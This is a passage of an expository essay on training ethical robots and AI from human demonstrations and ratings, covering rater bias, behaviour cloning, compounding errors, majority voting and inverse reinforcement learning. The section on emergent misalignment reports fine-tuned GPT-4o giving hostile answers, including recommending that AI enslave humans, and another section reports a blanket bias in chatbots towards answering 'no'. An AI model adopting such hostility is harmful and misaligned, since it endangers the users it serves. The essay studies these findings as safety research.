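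Groups rated the same kinds of answer differently. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on this measure than White participants did. These figures come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe differences in the odds of a higher rating, not distances along the five-point scale.

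The researchers then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups and repeated this with seven base models. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 points lower for toxicity, out of 100, than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'. The gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was similar. One possible reason is that stricter raters give a model more to correct than raters who already find most answers emotionally aware.

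These effects are fairly small. Training on everybody's ratings lowered toxicity by about 24 points, roughly seven times the gap between the models that learned from women and from men. The method of combining conflicting ratings also made more difference than the choice of raters. When the researchers kept only the majority's verdict on each answer, toxicity fell by about 16 points instead of 24. Averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all, even though it also left one number per answer. A majority vote discards the fact that some people objected strongly, much as the most-likely-action rule ignores a large minority of demonstrators.

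Ali and colleagues also measured how much people within each group agreed about toxicity. Agreement ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A handful of people from any of these groups, such as women, therefore cannot represent the whole group. Another language model scored most of the results. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but its errors could favour one group's idea of toxicity.

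*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is broader. It links the backgrounds and stated preferences of 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to their ratings in 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The UK and US samples roughly match the census, but the rest of the group is less balanced, and the dataset as a whole leans towards White, Western and educated people. All participants spoke English and had signed up to a website for paid research.

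Kirk and colleagues used the data in three case studies to examine whether different people start different discussions, whether they prefer different models, and how the choice of participants affects the welfare of the people who use the chosen model. They found that some groups brought up certain topics more often than their numbers would predict, although every topic attracted a varied set of people. The same could happen with demonstrations. For example, a group can be balanced overall even if a few believers provide nearly all the examples about religion, and a clone would then copy those few people on that topic.

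People don't always behave the way they think others should, so ratings of someone else's behaviour can differ from demonstrations. Ben may sincerely think that everyone should help a person who has fallen and still walk past when he is late. The gap between men's and women's ratings therefore cannot be used to predict a gap between male and female shoppers. The finding that applies to demonstrations is that when the data from two groups differ, the models trained on them tend to differ too. With ratings, the direction is hard to guess in advance, since the groups that gave higher marks for emotional awareness produced the models that scored lower on it. Recorded behaviour gave a simpler result in the cooking experiment, where the agent that learned from the more generous players was the more generous one.

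Readers of research on ethical agents often cannot tell which group an agent has learned from. In their review of reinforcement learning and machine ethics, Vishwanath and colleagues asked who decides what counts as ethical in each system. They assigned 14 of the papers to five categories: designers, users, cooperating humans, expert demonstrators, and teams of people and machines. They give the total number of papers as 62 in one place and 48 in another, so the 14 make up either 23% or 29%. They conclude that most of the systems come with no explicit statement of whose ethics they follow, which leaves an outsider with no basis for estimating r.

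### When a few people are enough

One could object that this concern about sampling is excessive because almost everyone agrees on the basics. For example, we don't need a large survey of shoppers to learn that a robot should not knock over a child.

Meng's identity supports this objection in one kind of case, where everybody behaves in the same way. Then σ is zero, so the error is zero however unusual the participants are in other respects, and one person is enough. The most-likely-action rule needs less agreement. If every kind of person does the right thing more than half the time, the mix of people cannot change the robot's choice.

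Cross-cultural evidence supports the objection for some norms. In the survey that accompanied the PRISM conversations, most participants agreed that a language model should be factual, fluent and helpful. On average, they rated the importance of each between 86 and 89 out of 100, with little spread. A small group may well be enough for these qualities. Participants disagreed much more about how important it was for a model to reflect their own values, with an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

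Helping others is an intermediate case. In the 2023 version of their paper, Oliveira and colleagues assume, without testing it, that altruism is desirable in all cultures. They also cite research that found large differences in altruistic behaviour between countries. The punishment of unfairness varies too. In *Reinforcement learning of altruistic punishment differs between cultures and across the lifespan*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave people social rewards for punishing unfair divisions of resources. Chinese participants adjusted their behaviour to this feedback faster than Americans did. Chinese adults were also slower to learn to punish members of their own group than outsiders, a pattern the researchers did not find in American adults. A robot learning whether to confront a queue-jumper could therefore learn different behaviour in China than in the United States.

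Even when people agree about a norm, they may follow it at different rates, and demonstrations record only what they do. Among the Latino players in the cooking game, the standard deviation of sharing was 0.28, larger than the average of 0.24. A developer who picked three of these players could easily get three who shared almost nothing.

The norms that people follow most uniformly, such as paying before leaving, are often ones that developers can write as rules. Demonstrations are most useful for norms that developers can't write as rules, and people probably differ more on those.

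Uniform behaviour can also be bad. If nearly every shopper in town pretends not to notice a man begging at the entrance, σ is close to zero, and three or four demonstrators are enough to teach the robot to ignore him.

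## Which human mistakes are copied, averaged out or made worse

Demonstrations from a perfectly representative group of shoppers would make the supermarket robot's conduct more typical, but typical conduct includes mistakes. Training copies some of these mistakes and removes others. It can also make a mistake more common than it was among the demonstrators, or produce one that none of them made.

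### The two parts of the shortfall

Let J be the expected total reward of a policy, by whatever standard the designer wants the robot to meet. The robot's shortfall then splits into two parts:

J(best) − J(learned) = [J(best) − J(demonstrator)] + [J(demonstrator) − J(learned)]

With several demonstrators, J(demonstrator) is their average. The first bracket measures how far people fall short of the best available conduct, and the second measures what the robot loses by copying them imperfectly.

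Suppose a robot meets 100 fallen people and earns one point for each person it stops for. The best policy scores 100, shoppers average 60, and a robot trained on a few recordings of those shoppers scores 52. The robot loses 40 points because the shoppers it copies don't always stop, and another 8 because it copies them imperfectly. More recordings of the same shoppers can reduce only the 8-point loss.

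In *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) argue that an imitating agent with no reward or other correcting signal cannot outperform its demonstrator, a limit they call a performance "ceiling". Their own agent exceeds this limit because it also learns from rewards by trial and error. That works in their test environments, which come with a reward function, but designers turn to demonstrations of ethical conduct because they don't have one.

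A robot can exceed this ceiling, because the second bracket can be negative. If 60% of shoppers stop in every such situation, a robot that follows the most-likely-action rule and has enough data will stop for all 100 people. It then does 40 points better than the shoppers it copied, which cancels their shortfall.

More data does not always remove the loss from copying either. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) traces that loss to three causes. Training may fail to find the best policy the model could represent, there may be too few demonstrations, or the model may be unable to represent the demonstrator's policy. The last problem, called *misspecification*, remains however much data or computation is used. For example, a human driver at a junction may respond to a hand gesture that a self-driving car cannot recognise.

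Suppose the supermarket robot has no microphone, so it cannot tell a customer groaning on the floor from one crouching to reach the bottom shelf. Suppose also that shoppers stop for 90% of the groaning customers and none of the crouching ones, and that the robot meets both equally often. The robot treats both as a single situation in which people stop 45% of the time, so under the most-likely-action rule it never stops, even though the shoppers made few mistakes.

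When a robot cannot do what the best demonstrators do, it may learn more from less able ones. In simulated movement tasks, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues found that agents that could not reproduce the expert's behaviour did better when they practised from situations in both expert and less expert recordings. The situations in the less expert recordings were easier for them to reach. Similarly, a robot without arms has more to learn from a frail shopper who calls a member of staff to help a fallen person than from a strong one who lifts the person up.

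### How copying errors build up over a long task

Scoring each encounter separately ignores the reward lost when one error leads to another. A robot that makes a small error may end up somewhere no shopper went, where it has nothing to copy and is more likely to err again. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that these compounding errors can make the loss grow with the square of the task's length.

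Suppose that, in situations the demonstrator visits, a clone chooses a different action with probability ε at each of T steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an upper limit of T²ε on the expected number of mistakes, rather than Tε. This is because the clone has at most an ε chance of going wrong for the first time at each step, and going wrong can cause mistakes at up to T steps.

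For a shopping trip of 500 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, a robot that recovered immediately would make an average of 0.05 mistakes per trip. A robot that never recovered would spend an average of about 12 steps per trip off course, and the upper limit on that average is 25. In some problems, the number of off-course steps does grow with the square of the trip's length, so a much lower limit cannot hold for every task.

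Very good demonstrators create a particular difficulty for ethics, because they rarely show how to put a mistake right. A careful shopper never knocks a child over with her trolley, so her recordings don't show how to comfort the child or find the parents afterwards. The robot will need to know this if it ever causes such an accident. Recordings of clumsier shoppers who put things right could be more useful here than faultless recordings.

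Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The developer lets the partly trained robot act, asks a demonstrator what they would have done in each situation the robot reached, adds the answers to the dataset and trains the robot again. After enough rounds, the data covers the situations that the robot's mistakes lead to. The loss then grows roughly in proportion to T instead of T², provided a demonstrator who took over after a mistake could soon recover from it. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

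In a shop, DAgger would have the developer collect Ben's answers about what he would do, instead of a record of how he behaves. Ben usually walks past a fallen person, but if the developer shows him a picture of one and asks what he would do, he may well say that he would stop. His answers would then correct some of his own mistakes as well as the robot's.

Later theory has narrowed the worry about compounding errors. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) restates a 2024 result about cloning with the usual training objective, the sum of log π(aᵢ | sᵢ). If the model can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly, the clone's trips come to resemble the demonstrator's at a rate that depends on the number of recorded trips and not on their length. This is because adding up the log-probabilities of the actions amounts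 to fitting the whole trip at once. The older bound takes the error rate per step as given, but for a fixed number of trips, fitting whole trips lowers that rate as the trips get longer.

A shopping robot is unlikely to meet the conditions for this guarantee. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that when the model cannot represent the demonstrator's policy, errors can again grow with the length of the task. Any training objective that adds up a separate score for each step has this problem. Methods that avoid it exist in principle, but they need an impractical amount of computation. In experiments on tasks where the agent cannot observe everything that matters, *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that errors compounded strongly with cloning and less with DAgger. Earlier experiments on similar tasks, using models that could represent the expert, had found little compounding. A model's inability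 to represent the demonstrator's policy therefore looks like a deeper cause of compounding than a shortage of data.

Robots face a further difficulty because their actions are continuous. A language model picks from a fixed list of word pieces and can match the demonstrator's choice exactly, whereas a robot that turns its wheels by an angle will nearly always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that for simple, smooth policies the resulting error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that settles on its own after a disturbance. In one of their simulations, a policy that did nothing was eventually closer to the expert's path than every learned policy, because its errors did not accumulate.

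The same paper explains why robots often work better than this result suggests. Many robot policies now commit to a short sequence of actions at a time, or use diffusion models, which can represent complicated distributions of actions. Both techniques reduced the errors in the simulations. Even with plain cloning, errors compound only to a limited extent if the expert's recorded paths are sufficiently spread out. Shoppers who wander a little may therefore provide better training data than shoppers who all follow the perfect route.

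### How a copy can beat the people it copied

Zhang and colleagues showed that, for single choices and equal contributions from demonstrators, a clone that samples from the pooled policy cannot beat its best demonstrator, but one that follows the most-likely-action rule can, because the rule discards less popular actions. In practice, engineers adjust the *sampling temperature*. At a temperature of 1, the system samples from the probabilities it learned. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely action, and a temperature near zero is nearly the same as the most-likely-action rule. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a low enough temperature beats the best demonstrator whenever the most-likely-action rule does.

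One such case is a single demonstrator who knows the right action but sometimes acts at random. Another is a group of specialists. Suppose a nurse always responds correctly to a fall but guesses among three responses to a lost child, while a teacher does the reverse. In either emergency, the pooled policy gives the right response a probability of two-thirds (the average of 1 and 1/3) and each wrong response one-sixth. If falls and lost children are equally common, the nurse and the teacher are each right two-thirds of the time, while a robot that takes the pooled policy's most likely action is always right.

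Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, using about a billion games from the website Lichess. They trained three models to predict the text of each game, limiting the training games to players rated up to 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for the third. A player rated 1500 should score roughly 95% against one rated 1000. The models received only the list of moves so far, without the board position or any information about which moves were good. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty.

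At near-zero temperature, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The first model therefore surpassed its best demonstrators by nearly 500 points. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its best demonstrators.

Most of the improvement came from a few positions. In games played by the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly zero raised its estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to just under 40% on average, but by more than five percentage points in some positions. We would expect this if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and occasionally make a disastrous one. When different players blunder in different ways, the sensible move usually remains the most common.

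Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because its players were too alike. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, players' choices varied less as the rating limit rose. Random slips may explain the difference between players rated 1000 and 1500, but they do not explain the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. Perhaps hardly any player around 1500 has the understanding needed to play better, so a vote among them cannot supply it.

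### Independent and shared errors

An *independent error* is a mistake that one demonstrator makes and others don't tend to make. A *shared error* is one that many demonstrators make in the same situation and in the same direction. The most-likely-action rule treats the two differently.

Suppose each demonstrator chooses between two options and errs 30% of the time in every situation, independently of the others. The pooled policy then gives the right action a probability of 0.7. If the robot takes the most common action, it has a 30% chance of learning the wrong one from a single record of a situation. That chance falls to about 8% with 11 records and to less than one in 50,000 with 101, and it approaches zero as more records are added.

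Suppose that 60% of drivers roll slowly through a stop sign instead of stopping. A car that samples its actions from their behaviour also rolls through 60% of the time. A car that always takes the most likely action rolls through every time, even though 40% of drivers stopped. More data from similar drivers would only make that car more certain to choose wrongly.

Demonstrators err 30% of the time overall in every row of the table, so a developer who knows only the average error rate cannot tell which of these results she will get.

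| Pattern of mistakes | Errors when sampling | Errors under the most-likely-action rule |
|---|---|---|
| Each person errs 30% of the time in every situation | 30% | 0% |
| Everyone errs in the same 30% of situations | 30% | 30% |
| 60% of people err in half of situations, and nobody errs in the rest | 30% | 50% |

Sampling gives the same error rate in every row, so it is the safer choice when the developer doesn't know which mistakes people share. But a developer who uses it loses the chance to remove the mistakes people make independently.

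A model can learn the right action even when most demonstrators choose a wrong one. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, invented a network of facts about fictional people and places and created 100 simulated experts. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and had a randomly chosen false belief about each of the others. A language model trained on text generated by these experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer, but its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20% when it sampled at a temperature of 1.

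The model could beat the experts it learned from by so much because their false beliefs differed. On a typical question, about 20 of the 100 experts believed the truth, and the other 80 were split among many falsehoods. If those 80 had all believed the same falsehood, the model would have learned it. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it, so a developer cannot assume that popular answers are right.

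A model can still overcome shared misconceptions if the people who know a subject supply most of the data on it. The weights wᵢ(s) in the formula for the pooled policy are then largest for the people who act best in situation s. Trained first-aiders might contribute most of the recordings of falls. But the weights can also be largest for people who act badly. Someone who enjoys confronting strangers could contribute most of the recordings of arguments in the checkout queue.

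Independent errors can also be hard to remove in a long task, because averaging out a mistake takes several records of the same situation. If a shopper has a 5% chance of making a mistake at each of 200 steps, the chance of a faultless trip is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about one in 28,500. If each mistake leads to a new situation, the developer will have plenty of records of the first few steps of a faultless trip but almost none of the last few.

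In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) modelled a demonstrator who follows a good policy but has a fixed chance of acting at random at every step. They proved that, for any method that learns from recordings alone, the number of recordings needed to match the good policy grows exponentially with the length of the task in the worst case, even if the learner is told exactly how the mistakes arise. The 2024 result about cloning does not help, because it only guarantees a good copy of the demonstrator, including the random actions.

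The number grows much more slowly if the learner can ask the same unreliable demonstrator about situations it has reached itself. Each answer may still be wrong, but the learner can collect many answers about the later stages of a good trip. Sriraman and colleagues trained models to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by seven, showing their working. The teacher had a 20% chance of an error at each symbol, and everything it wrote after the first error was random. Cloning taught the student model nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the teacher. Asking the teacher about the student's own work led to perfect accuracy, but only when the student produced that work by always choosing its most likely next symbol.

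### Which kind moral failings are

Some moral failings are nearly independent errors. When someone falls in a shop, one shopper may not notice because she is reading a label, and another may think the person is looking for something under the shelf. These mistakes depend on details that differ between shoppers, so other people's demonstrations can outweigh them.

Other failings mostly go in one direction, so they don't average out. Helping takes time and effort, which pushes nearly everybody towards doing too little, and hardly anyone helps too much by mistake. This pressure also rises and falls for many people at once. If 10% of shoppers walk past a fallen person on a quiet morning but 70% do so just before closing time, a robot that copies the most likely action in each situation will always help in the morning and never help just before closing time.

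Moral choices also tend to offer fewer wrong options than chess or trivia. A chess position may allow dozens of bad moves that split the vote, so a good move can win with only a minority. A shopper who finds a wallet can hand it in or keep it, so if most people keep it, the honest minority is outvoted.

Shared failings are also harder to detect. Disagreement between demonstrators gives the developer a warning that some of them are wrong, but when they all pretend not to see a man begging at the entrance, the data looks clean, and a consistency check would rate it as more reliable than the data on falls. Simulations can miss the problem too. In the scenario where Wu and Lin had simulated people follow the ethical rules with 95% probability, the departures were random, so they could not show what happens when people make the same mistake.

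A model trained on human data does not necessarily reproduce every shared failing. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. In the dilemmas that set a person's own interest against the common good, the models were more altruistic than the participants. This is weak evidence about a robot trained on recorded conduct, because the models were only giving answers about what to do and had nothing of their own at stake.

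The other dilemmas set the benefits of an action against a moral rule. On these, the models showed a stronger *omission bias* than people did, as they usually favoured doing nothing over acting. Cheung and colleagues found the same pattern in a second study with 474 participants, and in a third with 491 that used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

In the second study, most of the models also tended to answer "no" whatever the question, a bias that people did not have. Such a model would answer "no" both when asked whether someone should report a colleague and when asked whether the person should keep quiet, so its advice would depend on the wording of the question. No moral theory recommends opposite actions in the same situation because of the wording, whereas it is debatable whether a preference for inaction is a mistake, since some theories treat causing harm as worse than allowing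 it.

In a fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a predictor of text into a chatbot, and concluded that both biases probably arise during fine-tuning. Learning to predict a huge amount of human writing was therefore not enough to produce them. This is evidence against the explanation that the models exaggerate a human tendency in the way a majority vote would.

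Fine-tuning often combines training on written demonstrations with training on people's ratings, so comparing models before and after fine-tuning cannot show which of the two caused a change. Contractors may have written unusually cautious answers, or raters may have preferred them. In either case, a small group's habits would have overridden those of the much larger population that wrote the original text. The bias towards "no" is harder to explain this way, because the participants in the studies did not share it. It may be a side effect of teaching models to refuse harmful requests, which involves many examples of saying no, but the studies do not test this.

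### How a narrow flaw can spread

A flaw in one kind of demonstration can also change a model's behaviour in unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known example in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it.

The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On a selected set of eight questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. Some of these answers recommended that AI enslave humans. The original model and a version trained on secure code almost never gave such answers.

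Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the users' requests, so that each user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. This model did not become broadly hostile, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change. The effect also depended on whether the examples showed an assistant helping someone or secretly putting them at risk.

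In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also from 2025, researchers at OpenAI looked inside such models and found a pattern of internal activity that was strongest on text associated with morally questionable characters. The pattern became more active after fine-tuning on bad examples. Strengthening it in a normal model led to more harmful answers, and weakening it in a fine-tuned model led to fewer. A plausible interpretation is that a model already has something like a general disposition to behave as a villain would, and that training can easily make 6,000 pieces of sabotage more probable by strengthening that disposition, which affects everything else the model does. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the effect of the bad ones.

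Even when such a model copies its demonstrations very accurately, the second part of its shortfall can be large. The loss appears on questions the demonstrations never covered, so a developer who tests only on programming tasks will not see it.

The experiment is an extreme case, because every example was bad in the same way, whereas an ordinary group of demonstrators would be mixed. It suggests that in the supermarket, the apparent reason for a lapse may matter as much as the lapse. If a shopper walks past a fallen person because a display blocks her view, the recording shows someone who didn't see him. But if she looks at him, checks the time and hurries on, it is an example of indifference, which a model might also apply to the lost child in the next aisle.

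## Inferring what flawed demonstrators value

A majority vote cannot correct a failing that most shoppers share. Inverse reinforcement learning might, because it tries to infer people's aims from their behaviour, and people often fall short of their aims. A shopper may care about strangers and still hurry past one who needs help. If the supermarket robot could learn that she cares, it could act on that concern more reliably than she does.

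Inferring people's aims from their behaviour already works in some everyday cases. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Routes recommended using these inferred preferences were 16% to 24% better.

### The noisy-choice model

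To infer aims from imperfect behaviour, a developer has to assume something about how people make mistakes. The usual assumption is that people choose better actions more often, but not always:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in situation s, including its later consequences, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The number β measures how consistently the person picks the better action. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always chooses the best action.

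With two actions, the formula rearranges to give the difference in their values:

Q(help) − Q(walk on) = (1/β) × log(probability of helping / probability of walking on)

Suppose a person helps an injured stranger in 2 cases out of 10. With β = 1, the inferred reward for helping minus the inferred reward for walking on is log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. Because walking on scores higher, a robot that maximises the inferred reward never helps.

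That conclusion holds for every positive β, because the difference is always negative. It is −2.77 with β = 0.5 and −0.14 with β = 10. Random slips pull a choice between two actions towards 50-50, so they can explain why someone who values helping does it only 60% of the time, but not why they would do it only 20% of the time.

The formula can also describe a person who makes no mistakes. Rawat and Rust show that economists derive it by assuming that people always choose the best action, but that which action is best depends partly on passing considerations the observer cannot see. On this interpretation, something unrecorded made helping worthwhile on two occasions, and the person was right to walk past on the other eight.

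### Two readings of the same record

Now suppose haste or fear makes stopping feel worse by 3, and the person would not endorse this effect if she thought about it. Her behaviour then reflects the value of helping minus 3. Since that comes to −1.39, helping must be worth +1.61 to her. A robot that acts on that value alone always helps.

Both readings predict that she helps 20% of the time, so we cannot tell from her behaviour which is right. Any penalty above 1.39 that she does not endorse reverses what the robot does.

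The developer could also record her on days when she has plenty of time. If she then helps 83% of the time, which is what a value of 1.61 predicts when nothing holds her back, haste is probably what stops her on other days. But she might think she was right to hurry, perhaps because she had to collect a child from school. Then the penalty of 3 is one of her values, and the robot should take it into account. More recordings can show that haste affects her, but not whether she endorses its effect.

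*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a similar ambiguity in how people teach robot arms. A person who shows a robot how to carry coffee past a laptop may pass it at varying distances because she doesn't care about the laptop, or because she is concentrating on keeping the cup upright. In the paper's model, each feature of the task has a weight, which measures how much she cares about it, and its own β, which measures how much attention she pays to it. Only the product of the two affects her behaviour, so if her attention to the laptop is close to zero, any weight fits what she does.

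Their solution is for the robot to identify features that vary widely between demonstrations, name one it is uncertain about, and request new demonstrations that take it into account. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations given after such an explanation improved the learned reward's score by 0.021 on a normalised scale, while those given without one lowered it by 0.018.

The researchers told participants beforehand which four things mattered, so the study shows that a reminder helps people demonstrate values they have been given. Learning a shopper's own values this way would be harder, because she knows what a decent person is supposed to say about a fallen stranger. The method could also miss a shared failing, such as avoiding the man begging at the entrance, because it treats low variation as a sign of proper attention to a feature.

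### What more situations can settle

Even when a demonstrator makes no mistakes, many reward functions can fit their behaviour. Rawat and Rust give an extreme example, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. For the person above, the rewards are −1.61 for helping and −0.22 for walking on. A reward defined this way fits any behaviour perfectly, but it can fail in a new place. If shoppers walk on because their shop has a first-aider at every till, a robot with this reward will also walk on in a shop with no first-aiders.

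Watching people in different circumstances can resolve this kind of ambiguity. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) cites results showing that two sufficiently different environments can be enough. Its own method chooses which environment to observe next and needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods.

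These guarantees assume that the demonstrator follows the noisy-choice model with a known β. If she doesn't, the robot's performance drops further, in proportion to how far she falls short of the behaviour the model predicts. More varied recordings can therefore reveal a lot about what a reliable demonstrator values, but the developer can't use them to tell which of an unreliable demonstrator's actions were mistakes.

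### Why any values can fit any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this problem. They explain a person's behaviour using a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and limitations. An observer sees only the behaviour the two produce together.

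For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward, because one possible planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward is. So even someone who knew exactly what a shopper would do in every situation could not work out what she values. And whatever policy a robot follows, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the shopper's behaviour.

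When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They show that three absurd explanations are among the simplest.

| What the person values | How she plans | What a robot with her values would do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: every action is worth 0 | She acts as she does whatever the rewards are | Anything at all |
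| Exactly what she does: 1 for her actual choice, 0 for any other | She always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Copy her |
| The opposite of what she does: −1 for her actual choice, 0 for any other | She always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Anything except what she does |

Any explanation must reproduce the person's behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Each absurd explanation adds only a few lines to that shortest program. A sensible explanation, such as "she wants to help but haste gets in the way", must also specify which of her actions are mistakes and how serious they are, so it is probably longer. A preference for simplicity therefore counts against it.

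Every sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has a mirror image, in which all her values are reversed and she tries to satisfy them as little as possible. The mirror image is about as simple as the original, so simplicity gives almost no reason to think that the shopper likes helping people rather than hating it.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not prove that sensible explanations are longer, which makes this part of the argument weaker. They conjecture it partly because people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently and individuals change their minds about what is rational. The rest of the argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is very short.

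They conclude that a developer needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these. Examples include "people generally don't want strangers to suffer" and "haste is a poor reason to leave someone on the floor". People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody has acted irrationally. The result therefore doesn't rule out successful inference, as long as the developer supplies some of these assumptions.

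Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. Suppose Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. She acts the same way in both cases, but for different reasons. We could check whether a computer program used the cards or Bob's behaviour if we knew what each part of the program represented, but we can't yet do this with a human brain.

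### Modelling people's biases

Most researchers who infer rewards work with assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, who built specific biases into the planner and inferred a person's bias and preferences together. One such bias is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t days away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its full value.

Suppose that stopping to help costs a shopper 2 points immediately and brings 3.5 points of satisfaction a day later, and that the discount rate k is 1. In the shop, the satisfaction counts for 3.5/2 = 1.75, which is less than 2, so she walks on. If we had asked her the day before, the cost would have counted for 2/2 = 1 and the satisfaction for 3.5/3 = 1.17, so she would have promised to stop. If the developer has a record of both the promise and the lapse, hyperbolic discounting explains them better than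 random error does.

The developer still has to assume that the promise reflects the shopper's values better than the lapse does. That seems reasonable if she breaks a promise to help because she is in a hurry, but less obvious if she promises to confront shoplifters and then decides against it when facing an angry man.

Listing every bias in advance would take a lot of work, so in 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. One of their methods used tasks in which the person's rewards were already known, and the other assumed that the planner was close to optimal, which in practice avoided the mirror-image explanation. In a simple environment with simulated biases, both did better on average than methods that assumed perfect choices or random mistakes. But Hong, Bhatia and Dragan note in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022)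 that Shah and colleagues found it difficult to learn biases without prior knowledge. Both kinds of prior knowledge are scarce in ethics. The first method needs cases in which the developer already knows what people value, and the second needs people to act almost optimally, when someone who helps 2 times out of 10 may be far from optimal.

### How much harm a slightly wrong model does

No model of human error will be exact, so it matters how accurate one has to be. Hong and colleagues studied how errors in the model affect the inferred reward. They measured the model's error by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. It compares how the person really acts, given her true reward, with how the model expects someone with that reward to act. Under certain assumptions, they proved that

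expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The constant c measures how sharply the fit to the data worsens as the assumed reward moves away from the best-fitting one. Halving the model's error halves the limit on the squared error in the reward. The main assumption is roughly that making an option more valuable never makes a person less likely to choose it. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy this assumption, but they give a simple navigation example that does not.

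Hong and colleagues tested the idea with simulated biases and with recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The task was to infer the pad's location from their flying. The estimate steadily improved as the researchers changed their model of the players from near-perfect flying towards the way people actually flew. Small errors in the model never caused large errors in the result.

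The theorem is reassuring when biases are small. Suppose helping is worth 1.61 and the model overlooks a felt cost of only 0.3. The model predicts that the person will help 83% of the time, and she helps 79% of the time. The KL divergence is about 0.007, the inferred value is 1.31, and the robot still helps. With a felt cost of 3, she helps only 20% of the time. The divergence is then about 0.97, more than a hundred times larger, and the theorem does not guarantee a small error.

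The developer also can't use the theorem to check how good her model is, because the divergence depends on the person's true reward, which she doesn't know. Hong and colleagues could calculate it because they knew where the landing pad was. The guarantee can also be far too loose to be useful. Suppose there are two possible actions and rewards no larger than 1, and that a person multiplies the value of future rewards by 0.9 for each step of delay while the model assumes 0.95. The limit they derive for the KL divergence is then 40.

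Worst-case results are more worrying. Hong and colleagues proved that, when actions are continuous, a demonstrator can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model while the inferred reward is badly wrong. Their example changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the recordings, which they consider unlikely in practice. In a 2024 mathematical analysis, Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic, concluding that very mild errors in the assumed model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. The two positions are compatible because the reassuring theorem rules out the bad cases by assumption. The theorem also assumes that the data single out one reward, so it does not address the ambiguity that makes the helping example difficult.

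### Learning from demonstrators who all fall short

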